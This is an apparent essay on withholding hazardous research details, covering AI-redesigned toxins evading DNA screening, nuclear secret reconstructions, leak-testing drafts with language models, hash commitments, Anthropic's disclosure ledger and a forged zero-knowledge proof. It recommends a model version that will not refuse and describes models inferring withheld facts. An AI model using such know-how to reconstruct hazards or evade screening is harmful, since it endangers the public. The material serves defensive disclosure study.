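In October 2025, *Science* published a paper that came with a way to share sensitive findings, more than 13 years after the biosecurity board had asked for one. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations had studied whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software would no longer recognise them. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check whether an order matches a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen.

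Researchers generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern on computers and ran them through four screening tools. Many variants got past at least some of the tools. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers to improve them. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work. The details stayed sensitive partly because the tools still missed about 3% of those variants. The experiment doesn't show how many of the variants would be harmful, because the researchers did not make the proteins.

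The published paper describes the weakness, the tests and the improvement. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, controls access to the rest. It divides the material into tiers according to how much harm it could do:

- The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries.
- Higher tiers contain sensitive technical data.
- The most restricted material includes the software that could reproduce the work.

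An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft has given IBBIS money to keep the system running. IBBIS may release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation may take over if IBBIS closes.

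This solves several problems from the earlier cases. The authors do not decide which rivals may check their work, and the journal can tell readers where the missing details are. An organisation has accepted responsibility for those details, which no government agency was willing to do in 2012. The tiers also let someone who needs only a little of the data get it without receiving the most dangerous software.

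Sharing the withheld details only with approved applicants has limits. A confidentiality agreement cannot recover a file that someone has copied, and a committee may find it easier to judge a professor at a famous university than an unknown scientist in a country with few laboratories. Flu researchers in the countries worst affected by H5N1 might have faced this disadvantage. IBBIS could make such a disadvantage easier to detect by publishing how many requests it receives, where they come from and how many it refuses, without naming the applicants.

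### What American policy controls

The US government responded to the H5N1 dispute mainly by reviewing experiments before funding them. In March 2012, around the time the board reversed its advice, the government introduced a policy covering 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Researchers and their funders had to look for possible misuse and plan how to reduce it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the rules that followed.

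Under the 2013 rules for H5N1 experiments, one of the seven conditions for funding was that researchers expected to share their results broadly. The government would therefore avoid funding such an experiment if it thought it might later want to hide the results. This was a reasonable response to the lack of a channel for sharing withheld details with selected researchers, but it could not cover unexpected results, such as those of the Australian team that made mousepox more dangerous while trying to control mouse populations.

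Another of the seven conditions was that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it stopped researchers from creating a threat that would probably never have existed otherwise. He criticises the latest full policy, issued in May 2024, for omitting it. That policy still requires the benefits of research on a potential pandemic pathogen to justify the risks. Like the earlier policies, it applies only to government-funded research, and covering private research would require new regulations or a new law.

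On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It paused federal funding for what it called "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make pathogens more harmful) until the government had a new policy. It also stopped such funding in countries that the administration considered hostile or poorly supervised. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in early September without a replacement.

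Atanda and colleagues list the order as the government's present policy and the 2024 policy among six earlier ones. However, institutions had to follow the 2024 policy's review process as well as the pause, because the order did not simply cancel that policy. The order also required officials to develop a plan for research that receives no federal funding, which is the gap Epstein identifies.

Authors, their institutions and journals mostly decide what to remove from a finished paper. The government can, however, classify research that threatens national security, and export controls may apply when authors restrict access.

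### Helping defenders more than attackers

Lewis and colleagues advise favouring good actors over bad ones. Authors who consider only whether their methods are dangerous will often withhold them. Following this advice means also asking who would use the methods for defence, and whether those people could get them some other way.

The H5N1 case shows why it may be unclear whether to leave details out. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors. Publishing the details could help someone who wanted to start a pandemic, but withholding them could hinder scientists looking for a virus that was becoming contagious naturally, so an author cannot guard against both threats with one decision about open publication.

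Lewis and colleagues look for options between publishing everything and withholding it. An author can verify who receives the details, avoid pointing out how someone could misuse a discovery, or write in terms that specialists will understand and others may not. The need for laboratory skill also offers some protection, because papers rarely include the practical know-how that makes an experiment work. Lewis and colleagues accept that these barriers have drawbacks and may weaken as science becomes more accessible. Technical language is probably the weakest barrier now that anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a paper.

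Supporters of full openness have a strong practical case against withholding. When details are published, independent scientists can find mistakes, as they eventually did with type H, and more laboratories can work on a defence. A restriction may also fail, since Gottron and Shea note that a foreign journal could publish what an American one refuses, and that researchers can now reach a wide audience without a journal. Some critics add that censorship leads scientists to do worrying research in secret, where nobody can oversee it.

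Lewis and colleagues reply that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a severe danger does more harm than overestimating it. This argument is persuasive for a possible pandemic but less so for type H. They thought the worst realistic outcome of type H was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and secrecy slowed the work that would have reduced the uncertainty.

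Leaving details out of a paper is better than a general rule of openness, but only if the author can send those details to defenders another way. A shortened paper with a working channel gives defenders most of the benefit of full publication and attackers considerably less. Without a channel, the author withholds the details from both groups, and full publication may be better when many defenders need them. The board's decision on H5N1 was defensible for this reason, but it did not show that partial publication was a bad idea, because nobody had properly tried it.

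### The pump researcher's paper

Suppose the pump researcher wants to present her finding at a scientific conference before hospitals have installed the repair. The public warning is already out, so her paper has to include more that is useful to other researchers than the warning did. She can describe how she chose the pump, the harm she could cause in a laboratory, and how well switching off wireless updates prevented it. She leaves out the faulty check, the circumstances in which it fails, and the attack program.

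Her reviewers would then have to trust her on the main point. The independent laboratory that tested the pump could help by repeating the attack in private and letting her name the laboratory in the paper. The conference should know whether she paid for the test.

She should also arrange for an independent organisation to hold the withheld material, since she and the manufacturer both have an interest in who sees it. Makers of similar devices could apply for a description of the faulty check to look for the same mistake in their own products. A researcher working on attack detection might need the program as well, and would have to show that they could store it safely. In the paper, she should list what she has left out, explain why, and state where to apply for it.

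## Checking whether the published part gives away the rest

The pump researcher plans to list in her paper what she has left out. If she lists "the faulty check and the circumstances in which it fails", every reader will learn that a check is at fault, which is one of the facts she meant to withhold. "The technical cause of the flaw" would do just as well, since honest readers only need to know what to apply for. A reviewer with her guide would catch the problem with the first wording, because she marked that fact as withheld. A leak is harder to catch when she has marked every sentence involved as open and readers can learn the secret only by combining them.

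### How open statements combine

American officials call this problem compilation. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a set of individually unclassified items if the set reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The order still sets the rules for most government secrets, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by ISOO, the federal office that oversees classification.

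For nuclear secrets, the Department of Energy distinguishes "association" from "compilation". Association occurs when two or more different facts combine into a secret statement. Compilation occurs when the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large number of often similar items makes them sensitive. In a short draft, the concern is mainly association, since two or three sentences can be enough.

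Three of the lines the pump researcher marked as open illustrate this. Suppose the pump's update system has eight parts, and the manufacturer publishes notes on what it changed in each software version.

| Open line (invented case) | What a skilled reader can infer | Parts still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| "This pump's wireless updates have a flaw." | The fault is somewhere in the update system. | 8 |
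| "An outsider could use the flaw to change a patient's dose." | The fault is in a part that someone without an account can reach. | 3 |
| "The flaw affects this model and these software versions." | The fault arrived with the earliest of those versions, and the notes for that version mention a change to only one of the three parts. | 1 |

The third line is harmless alone because the notes describe dozens of changes and a reader would not know which one mattered. But a reader who has also seen the first two lines can identify the relevant change as the check on where an update comes from.

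She only has to change the third line. Hospitals need the first two to understand the danger, but she can make the third less specific by writing "all versions released before the repair". Some hospitals with unaffected older software would then switch off wireless updates unnecessarily, but that is a small drawback.

Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* defends this kind of remedy for government secrets. He starts from what he calls the keystone principle, that officials must not divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If someone can assemble a secret from unclassified pieces, an official has marked at least one piece wrongly and should withhold it. Classifying the assembled information would be futile, because an adversary can assemble it too.

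In the early 1980s a reporter asked for the Army's ratings of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, so a trial judge ordered the full set released, reasoning that different people could have requested the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the order in 1982 and accepted that the full set was secret. The DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training course for defense staff, still teaches that pieces of unclassified information may become classified when someone combines them.

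Quist has the better argument for anything meant for publication, since readers will have all the pieces anyway. He also points out that the other view is hard to apply in practice, because if the location of one missile silo is open but the locations of all 500 are secret, nobody can say whether to mark a list of 23 or 499 as secret.

He makes an exception for a compiler who adds expert judgement. A specialist who picks the three reliable papers out of a hundred has created new information, even though all hundred are public. The pump researcher could do this by accident if she cited the notes for one software version and ignored the others.

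Quist blames many of these errors on marking documents paragraph by paragraph, which encourages reviewers to overlook connections between paragraphs. He tells reviewers to assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with everything already released. A reviewer who knows the secret will struggle to imagine what such a reader could work out without it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory hired some physicists to test how much they could work out without the secret.

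### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts wondered how easily another, an "Nth country", could design one. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked young physicists to try designing one using only public information. The National Security Archive (2025), an institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving reports.

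David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began in the spring. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons, and according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), they knew little even about reactors when they arrived. They could read any unclassified literature and ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments based on open information.

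The laboratory tried hard not to help the physicists by accident. They worked apart from other staff and communicated only in writing with the committee that supervised them, because a raised eyebrow could have revealed that they were on the right track. Staff answered questions but volunteered nothing. James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the later briefings, compared the staff to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way.

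The laboratory had planned for one year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted their final draft report in December 1966. The work took about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the report and other documentation. The laboratory then evaluated the design in a "hypothetical test" and judged it credible. Frank later told Dobson that the finished device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

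Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, recalls that the summary report drew attention in 2003, when it seemed to be an official admission that weapon design had essentially no secrets left. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the physicists did not have to produce nuclear material or manufacture anything. According to an appendix, plants for making plutonium would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. The physicists also had the laboratory's computers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

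Two reviewers, Eby and Germain, criticised the design at the time. The Nuclear Museum quotes their finding that the laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' work, although redactions make it hard to tell how much the disagreement mattered.

According to Frank, the laboratory could disclose that the physicists in the experiment had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, but almost any further detail was secret. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications they read. Each item on it was public, but a list of the few that proved useful would save another designer much of the search.

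### The *Progressive* case

Twelve years after the experiment ended, the government faced a similar reconstruction, this time meant for publication. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from open sources and interviews and offered it to *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The editors argued that readers needed it to follow debates about nuclear weapons.

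The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes the lawsuit, in which the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate. The argument for withholding the operational layer is much the same. He wrote that a wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, but a wrong ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation.

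The two sides disagreed about how much the article added to what was already public. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of statements from the case, includes one from a member of a nuclear fusion journal's editorial board, who thought a person with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the principles in Morland's article from widely available information.

Other people then supplied evidence for his view. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, explained the secret in a letter to another senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed that letter in full on September 16, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The Justice Department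 gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

The suit ended because an order against one magazine could no longer protect a secret that a newspaper had published. Continuing also risked exposing documents the government had filed secretly. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, quotes the government's lawyers asking the court to safeguard those documents, some more sensitive than the article itself. An appeals court cancelled the order without deciding whether the government may suppress a secret that someone has assembled from public material, and the magazine published the article in November.

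By suing, the government told everyone that Morland was at least partly right and gave Hansen and the Argonne physicists a reason to look. The pump manufacturer would do the same if it objected only after the researcher had presented her paper. Anyone checking what a draft gives away should do so before strangers see it.

### What language models change

The Livermore physicists and Morland had to find their sources and read them. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has been trained on much of the public literature and can search for more. An attacker can also have it try the same puzzle hundreds of times, which few human experts would agree to do.

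A model can sometimes infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training material. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave OpenAI models extra training on the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a number. Afterwards, a model could say that the place was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

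The study included five such tasks. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could classify the coin as biased or fair, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could write out the function connecting them. The models were unreliable, though, especially when they were smaller or the pattern was complicated. A city's position is also unusually easy to infer, because a few distances are enough to calculate it.

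O'Brien, Casper and colleagues studied something closer to a real hazard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) and found that the models did not learn the dangerous knowledge from the remaining data. But the models could still use that information when someone included it with a question. The second result matters more for checking a draft, because an attacker will give the model the draft along with whatever a search turns up.

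Other researchers have tested how well models fill gaps in documents. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. The best agent met 21% of the weighted criteria. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training reached about 41% after 48 hours of work, well ahead of the model they were compared with. Those models date from early 2025 and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are weak evidence of what an agent could rebuild now.

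Anthropic published interviews with scientists about how they used AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary commercial models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific publications.

The studies mostly used harmless stand-ins, which differ from a dangerous method in ways that probably made the models' work easier. Machine-learning researchers usually want others to be able to repeat their work. The answers in Li's test were already online, so the models had to recognise them rather than discover them. A withheld weapons method might depend on unpublished measurements or on laboratory skill that no text conveys. None of these studies had a model reconstruct such a method, so claims that models can already do this need other evidence. The pump is closer to the stand-ins, because its secret is a short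 fact about software and the clues are in ordinary technical documents.

### Testing the draft

A discloser can combine the Livermore design with a language model. The test has six steps:

1. Before the test starts, someone who knows the secret writes down each withheld statement and what would count as finding it. Partial progress should count too. An outsider who narrows eight suspect parts to two has nearly finished, because an attacker can examine both.
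2. The discloser recruits a capable outsider who works in the field but has never seen the withheld material. She also chooses the strongest model she can run privately, in a version that will not refuse the task, since a refusal would reveal nothing about what the model could have worked out.
3. The outsider and the model each receive the draft and a stored collection of public sources. They work separately and in a closed setting.
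4. A second outsider and further runs of the model receive the same sources without the draft. Any difference between the two groups is a rough measure of what the draft adds.
5. Nobody who knows the secret talks to the participants. They submit written answers, with their confidence in each, and a scorer compares these with the list from the first step.
6. If a participant succeeds, the discloser asks which sentences helped, rewrites one of them and repeats the test with someone new.

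The test has to be run in a closed setting because it can leak information. A company that runs a chatbot may store the draft, and a search provider would learn where to look from a series of searches about one pump's update check. Government rules don't fully cover this. In its advice on using AI with sensitive information, ISOO (2026) acknowledges that agencies often adopt the technology faster than anyone can write guidance for it. The participants' notes need the same protection as the withheld details, for the same reason the Department of Energy still keeps the Livermore reading list secret.

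The following results for the pump are invented.

| Withheld statement | Model runs that found it without the draft | Model runs that found it with the draft | Outsider with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is in the check on where an update comes from. | 4 of 100 | 58 of 100 | Found it on the third day |
| The check fails in these circumstances. | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | Did not find it |
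| This program sends an update that passes the check. | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Did not find it |

The first row should stop publication until she has rewritten the draft, because the draft turns a rare guess into a likely one. The second row should stop it too, even though one success in a hundred could be luck. An attacker who owns a pump can test every answer the model gives and keep the one that works, so a low success rate doesn't offer much protection. It would offer more if each guess took months of laboratory work to check.

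The general rule is to stop if the draft makes anyone noticeably more likely to work out a withheld statement than public sources alone do. For the most dangerous statements, a single correct reconstruction from the draft should be enough reason to stop.

If the model had instead found the faulty check in 58 of 100 runs without the draft, the draft would add little, and withholding the detail would protect few patients. She should tell the manufacturer at once that strangers could probably find the fault already. She should also keep the test result private, since publishing it would confirm that the model's answer was right.

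Failing to reconstruct the secret is weaker evidence than succeeding. If the true chance of success is 1% per run, 100 runs will all fail about 37% of the time (0.99^100), but an attacker who makes 500 attempts at the same odds has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, when all of n independent runs fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% after 100 runs. Even that limit is optimistic if the runs all miss something that a different model would find.

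Time limits can mislead in the same way. The physicists in Livermore's experiment completed their first design some months after the planned year. If Livermore had stopped on schedule, it would have recorded a failure, and officials might have concluded that public sources were safe.

A negative result also goes out of date, because it covers only the people, models and documents in the test. An attacker may later have a better model, a friend at the manufacturer, or the repaired software to compare with the old version. The researcher should repeat the test before each new publication about the pump, using everything she has already released. If the draft passes, she can publish it, even though no test can rule out every reconstruction.

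### Redactions that do not remove anything

A draft can pass this test and still leak if someone prepares the final file carelessly. In 2009 the U.S. Transportation Security Administration posted an airport screening manual on a government contracting website. Someone had drawn black boxes over the sensitive passages without deleting the words underneath, so readers could recover the text by copying and pasting it. A blogger pointed out the mistake that December. The agency replied that the manual was an old version its officers had never used, but by then copies had spread beyond its control.

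Deleting words from a file does not always keep readers from recovering them. In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko showed that the exact spacing of the letters left in some PDF files can reveal a deleted name, because only certain names fit the gap. Files can also contain earlier drafts, comments and the full data behind a chart.

Inconsistent redaction can also leak information. If two reviewers black out different parts of the same document, a reader with both copies can see whatever either of them left visible. The Livermore reports contain such a mismatch, though it probably did no harm. The National Security Archive points out that reviewers apparently withheld from the later report a basic design choice that the summary report already discussed. It has appealed, arguing that the department may be hiding information it has already released.

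The pump researcher can avoid most of these errors by writing the public paper as a new document instead of blacking out the private one. She should then extract all the text from the finished file and search it for the withheld statements. The outsider and the model should receive the same file, because a test on her manuscript would miss anything she or the conference's software added later.

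## Proving the hazard is real without showing how it works

The pump researcher says that an outsider can change a patient's dose, but won't show anyone how. She could be mistaken, as the scientists who reported botulinum type H were about existing antitoxins. She could be right about the flaw but exaggerate how serious it is. She might also gain from the alarm, for example by selling security advice to hospitals. The manufacturer has the opposite interest, and if it denied the flaw, a hospital would have little basis for deciding whom to believe.

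An unsupported warning can also do harm by itself. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026), who lead quantum computing research at Google, point out that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. A baseless claim that someone will soon break its encryption could therefore cost its owners money even if no attack ever came.

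A discloser can support a claim without giving the details, mainly by publishing a hash commitment or a zero-knowledge proof, or by letting independent reviewers see everything and publish a verdict.

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file or to find a second file with the same code. The pump researcher could use one as follows:

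1. She writes a full report on the flaw.
2. She adds a long string of random characters to the file and keeps the file secret.
3. She computes the file's hash and publishes it with her warning.
4. When the details are safe to release, she publishes the whole file, including the random string.
5. Readers compute the hash of that file and compare it with the code she published earlier. If the two match, she had this exact text when she issued the warning.

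The random string in the second step stops an attacker from working out the hashed text by guessing. Suppose she hashed only the sentence "The fault is in the check on where an update comes from." The pump's update system has eight parts, so an attacker could write a similar sentence about each part, hash all eight and look for a match. The attacker would also have to guess her wording, but a computer can try millions of variations quickly. Adding a random four-digit number would barely help, because it raises eight candidates to only 80,000. With 64 random characters, there are too many possibilities for any computer to try.

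A hash does not show that the hidden text is true. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so the company could not safely describe them. Instead, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of more than a dozen reports and attack programs in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, and promised to release the documents later. They acknowledged in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

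A dishonest discloser could also commit to several contradictory claims and later reveal only the correct one. For example, someone who knew nothing about the pump could write eight reports, each blaming a different part, and publish all eight hashes. Once the manufacturer's repair showed which part was faulty, they could release the matching report and claim to have known all along. Readers can detect this trick only if they know how many hashes the discloser published and what happened to the others.

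### Anthropic's public ledger

In May 2026, Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes for flaws that its models had found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded an opening count of 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects.

Each entry is the hash of one finding's details. Anthropic reveals more as it reports the flaw to the software's maintainers.

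| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends them the report | Also the status of the finding, the date of discovery and any severity ratings |
| When the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project, the type of flaw and, unless Anthropic has retracted the publication, the document behind the hash |

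Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* normally sets the window at 90 days for reports sent before 2027. Until the window closes, an attacker who reads an entry can learn that a serious flaw exists somewhere among hundreds of projects, but not which project to examine.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how to check a hash and sets rules that make selective disclosure harder. The company never removes a hash, and it marks abandoned entries as withdrawn. However, if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the date. Outsiders cannot tell whether the finding was a false alarm or a known flaw, or whether Anthropic had edited the entry and listed it again.

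The commitment dates also require some trust, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. A copy of the page saved at the time would be better evidence. The list of fields in the hashed document does not mention a random string, but this probably matters little because an attacker would have to guess the document's technical description and steps for reproducing the flaw word for word.

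On November 2, 2026, the ledger held 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 flaws that maintainers had patched. Reviewers had judged 94.2% of 6,376 findings valid.

Those reviewers worked for six outside security firms that Anthropic had hired. They reproduced each flaw, rated its severity and, if it was real, wrote a report on it. The 94.2% therefore comes from people who tested the flaws, but it does not describe everything in the ledger. The models had proposed 37,966 candidates, and the reviewed ones are not a random sample because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

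The firms did not check 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws (63%), which went directly to maintainers. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts. About 12% of the reported flaws had patches, but the rest may still include real flaws because patches take time to write and release.

The total fell between October and November after Anthropic discovered that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another. The company disclosed and corrected the mistake. But outsiders could not have found it from the hashes, because two descriptions of the same flaw have different hashes.

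### Critics of Anthropic's claims

About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it had hardly changed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and another 168 that would reach it within a month. The ledger also left out the only new flaw that Anthropic had identified by its public reference number in April.

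Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. The missing flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, is now on the dashboard, and the number of patched flaws has risen from 27 to 629. The headline figures still omit the number of overdue findings. Publishing that number would show whether the company keeps its promises without revealing anything about a particular flaw.

Garrity also objected that the severity ratings came without the measurements behind them, so readers could not tell why one flaw was "high" and another "critical". The missing measurements matter because Anthropic's early evidence on severity may have been too favourable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. According to Garrity, Anthropic later acknowledged that the model had overestimated severity compared with outside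 reviewers. A hash would not show whether a rating was exaggerated.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) questions how much of an advance the model is, because the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Finding a flaw is easier for someone who already knows where to look, so the replication does not show that the cheaper models would have found the same flaws unaided. The ledger does not settle the question either, because the patches are good evidence that hundreds of the flaws were real but do not show whether another model could have found them.

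### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without waiting for the details to come out. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. Your friend hides them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same, you would have to guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers your friend has good reason to believe that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

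Google and its academic and industry partners used a more elaborate version of this idea in March 2026. Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web rely on elliptic curve cryptography to protect data and signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break it, though nobody has built one. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, that would do so with far fewer resources than earlier designs. One needs 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, a particularly resource-intensive operation. The other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

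Babbush and colleagues published these numbers because people who overestimate what an attack requires may wait too long to adopt new encryption. They had previously published such designs in full, but this time they withheld the circuits, which an attacker with a future quantum computer could use, so they needed another way to support the claim.

Google wrote a public checking program that takes a secret circuit as its input. The program computes the circuit's hash and uses the circuit's contents to generate 9,024 test problems, which prevents Google from choosing easy ones. It runs the circuit on every problem, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. Google ran the program inside a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly on a hidden input. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

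A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would often pass 100 tests, but its chance of passing all 9,024 tests in the proof is at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 10^39. Even repeatedly tweaking the circuit to get easier test problems would not realistically work. The proof therefore shows that each circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, which is accurate enough for the attack.

The proof covers only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the computation. The full attack performs this step 28 times. The low-qubit circuit uses at most 2.7 million gates each time, and looking up stored values adds about 0.2 million. Multiplying 2.9 million by 28 gives about 81 million, within the 90 million that Babbush and colleagues claim. Readers can check this arithmetic, but they have to rely on earlier published work for how the step fits into the whole attack.

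The proof also doesn't cover the paper's most alarming estimate, that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the error-prone components that make up logical ones) could find a key about nine minutes after receiving the matching public information. This assumes a machine much larger than any that exists that still keeps errors to about one in a thousand operations. In *Google Quantum AI Achieves 10x Reduction in Resources to Break Bitcoin's Cryptography*, the quantum-security consultant Ivezic (2026) estimates that manufacturers would have to scale up roughly 500 times from today's largest devices.

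A zero-knowledge proof also cannot hide what its public claim reveals. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their proof discloses two features of the design, both common in earlier work.

### How Trail of Bits forged a better proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of an apparently superior circuit without making any advance in quantum computing. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the results:

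| Claimed upper limit for one point addition | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The cryptography worked as intended. The faults were in Google's checking program, which did not confirm that every instruction in the secret file was valid. Trail of Bits wrote invalid instructions that still performed Toffoli gates but skipped the counter, so the program reported zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used about 6 million. A second fault let the circuit erase information in a way no quantum gate can, which made the circuit much easier to design. Google's unpatched software accepted the result as genuine.

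A specialist would probably have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits could have claimed any number of gates, including one slightly better than Google's.

As Trail of Bits itself says, the forgery did not refute Google's scientific claim, because it showed only that someone could cheat, not that Google had. Google patched the software and published a revised proof, and Babbush and colleagues state that the underlying circuits are unchanged. Until the patch, though, the proof on its own gave readers little reason to believe the claim, since a false claim could have come with an equally valid proof.

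Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs still require trust. Readers trust the checking program, the compiler that translates it for the computer and the proof system instead of a scientist's opinion. This is still an improvement when outsiders can inspect them. Trail of Bits found the faults only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for making a proof. A discloser who keeps the circuit secret should therefore publish the program that checks it.

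### The case against withholding the circuits

Because of Google's result, the consultancy Symbolic Software advised its clients to design all new systems to resist quantum computers. But its paper *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* criticises how Google supported the result. Cryptographers normally publish their work so that others can find mistakes or improve on it. A zero-knowledge proof lets readers verify only the claim the prover chose, so they cannot check the reasoning around it for errors. Symbolic Software also worries that less careful groups may copy a practice that is acceptable from Google. Ivezic adds that defenders use open publications to judge how soon they must change their systems.

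Google's defenders could reply that the public got the number it most needed, with far better support than an announcement alone would have provided. That is a good reply to people who would otherwise have had only Google's word, but not to researchers who wanted to find further improvements. Symbolic Software asked independent teams to try to reproduce the estimates.

In June, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported that researchers had matched and improved on the circuits Google withheld within about two months. In July, according to *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026), a Chinese team published a design that needs 835 logical qubits, compared with 1,175 in Google's proof. A lower qubit count alone does not make an attack easier, because designers can save qubits by using many more gates. But the published work is strong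 evidence that Google's claim was plausible, and it shows that withholding the circuits delayed others only briefly.

Gidney, a co-author of the paper, wrote that Google's team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". He compares secrets to lies because keeping one means keeping others. Elliptic curve circuits share parts such as adders and multipliers with other quantum circuits, so a team hiding an improvement in one must also hide it everywhere else it would be useful. Google's announcement may also have encouraged rivals by showing that a much better circuit was possible, which is another example of the idea hazard.

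Withholding the circuits was still a reasonable precaution, since nobody could use them until someone built a suitable machine, and they could be published later. Withholding details would be a poor choice for a hazard that defenders could fix only by studying them.

### Reviewers who see everything

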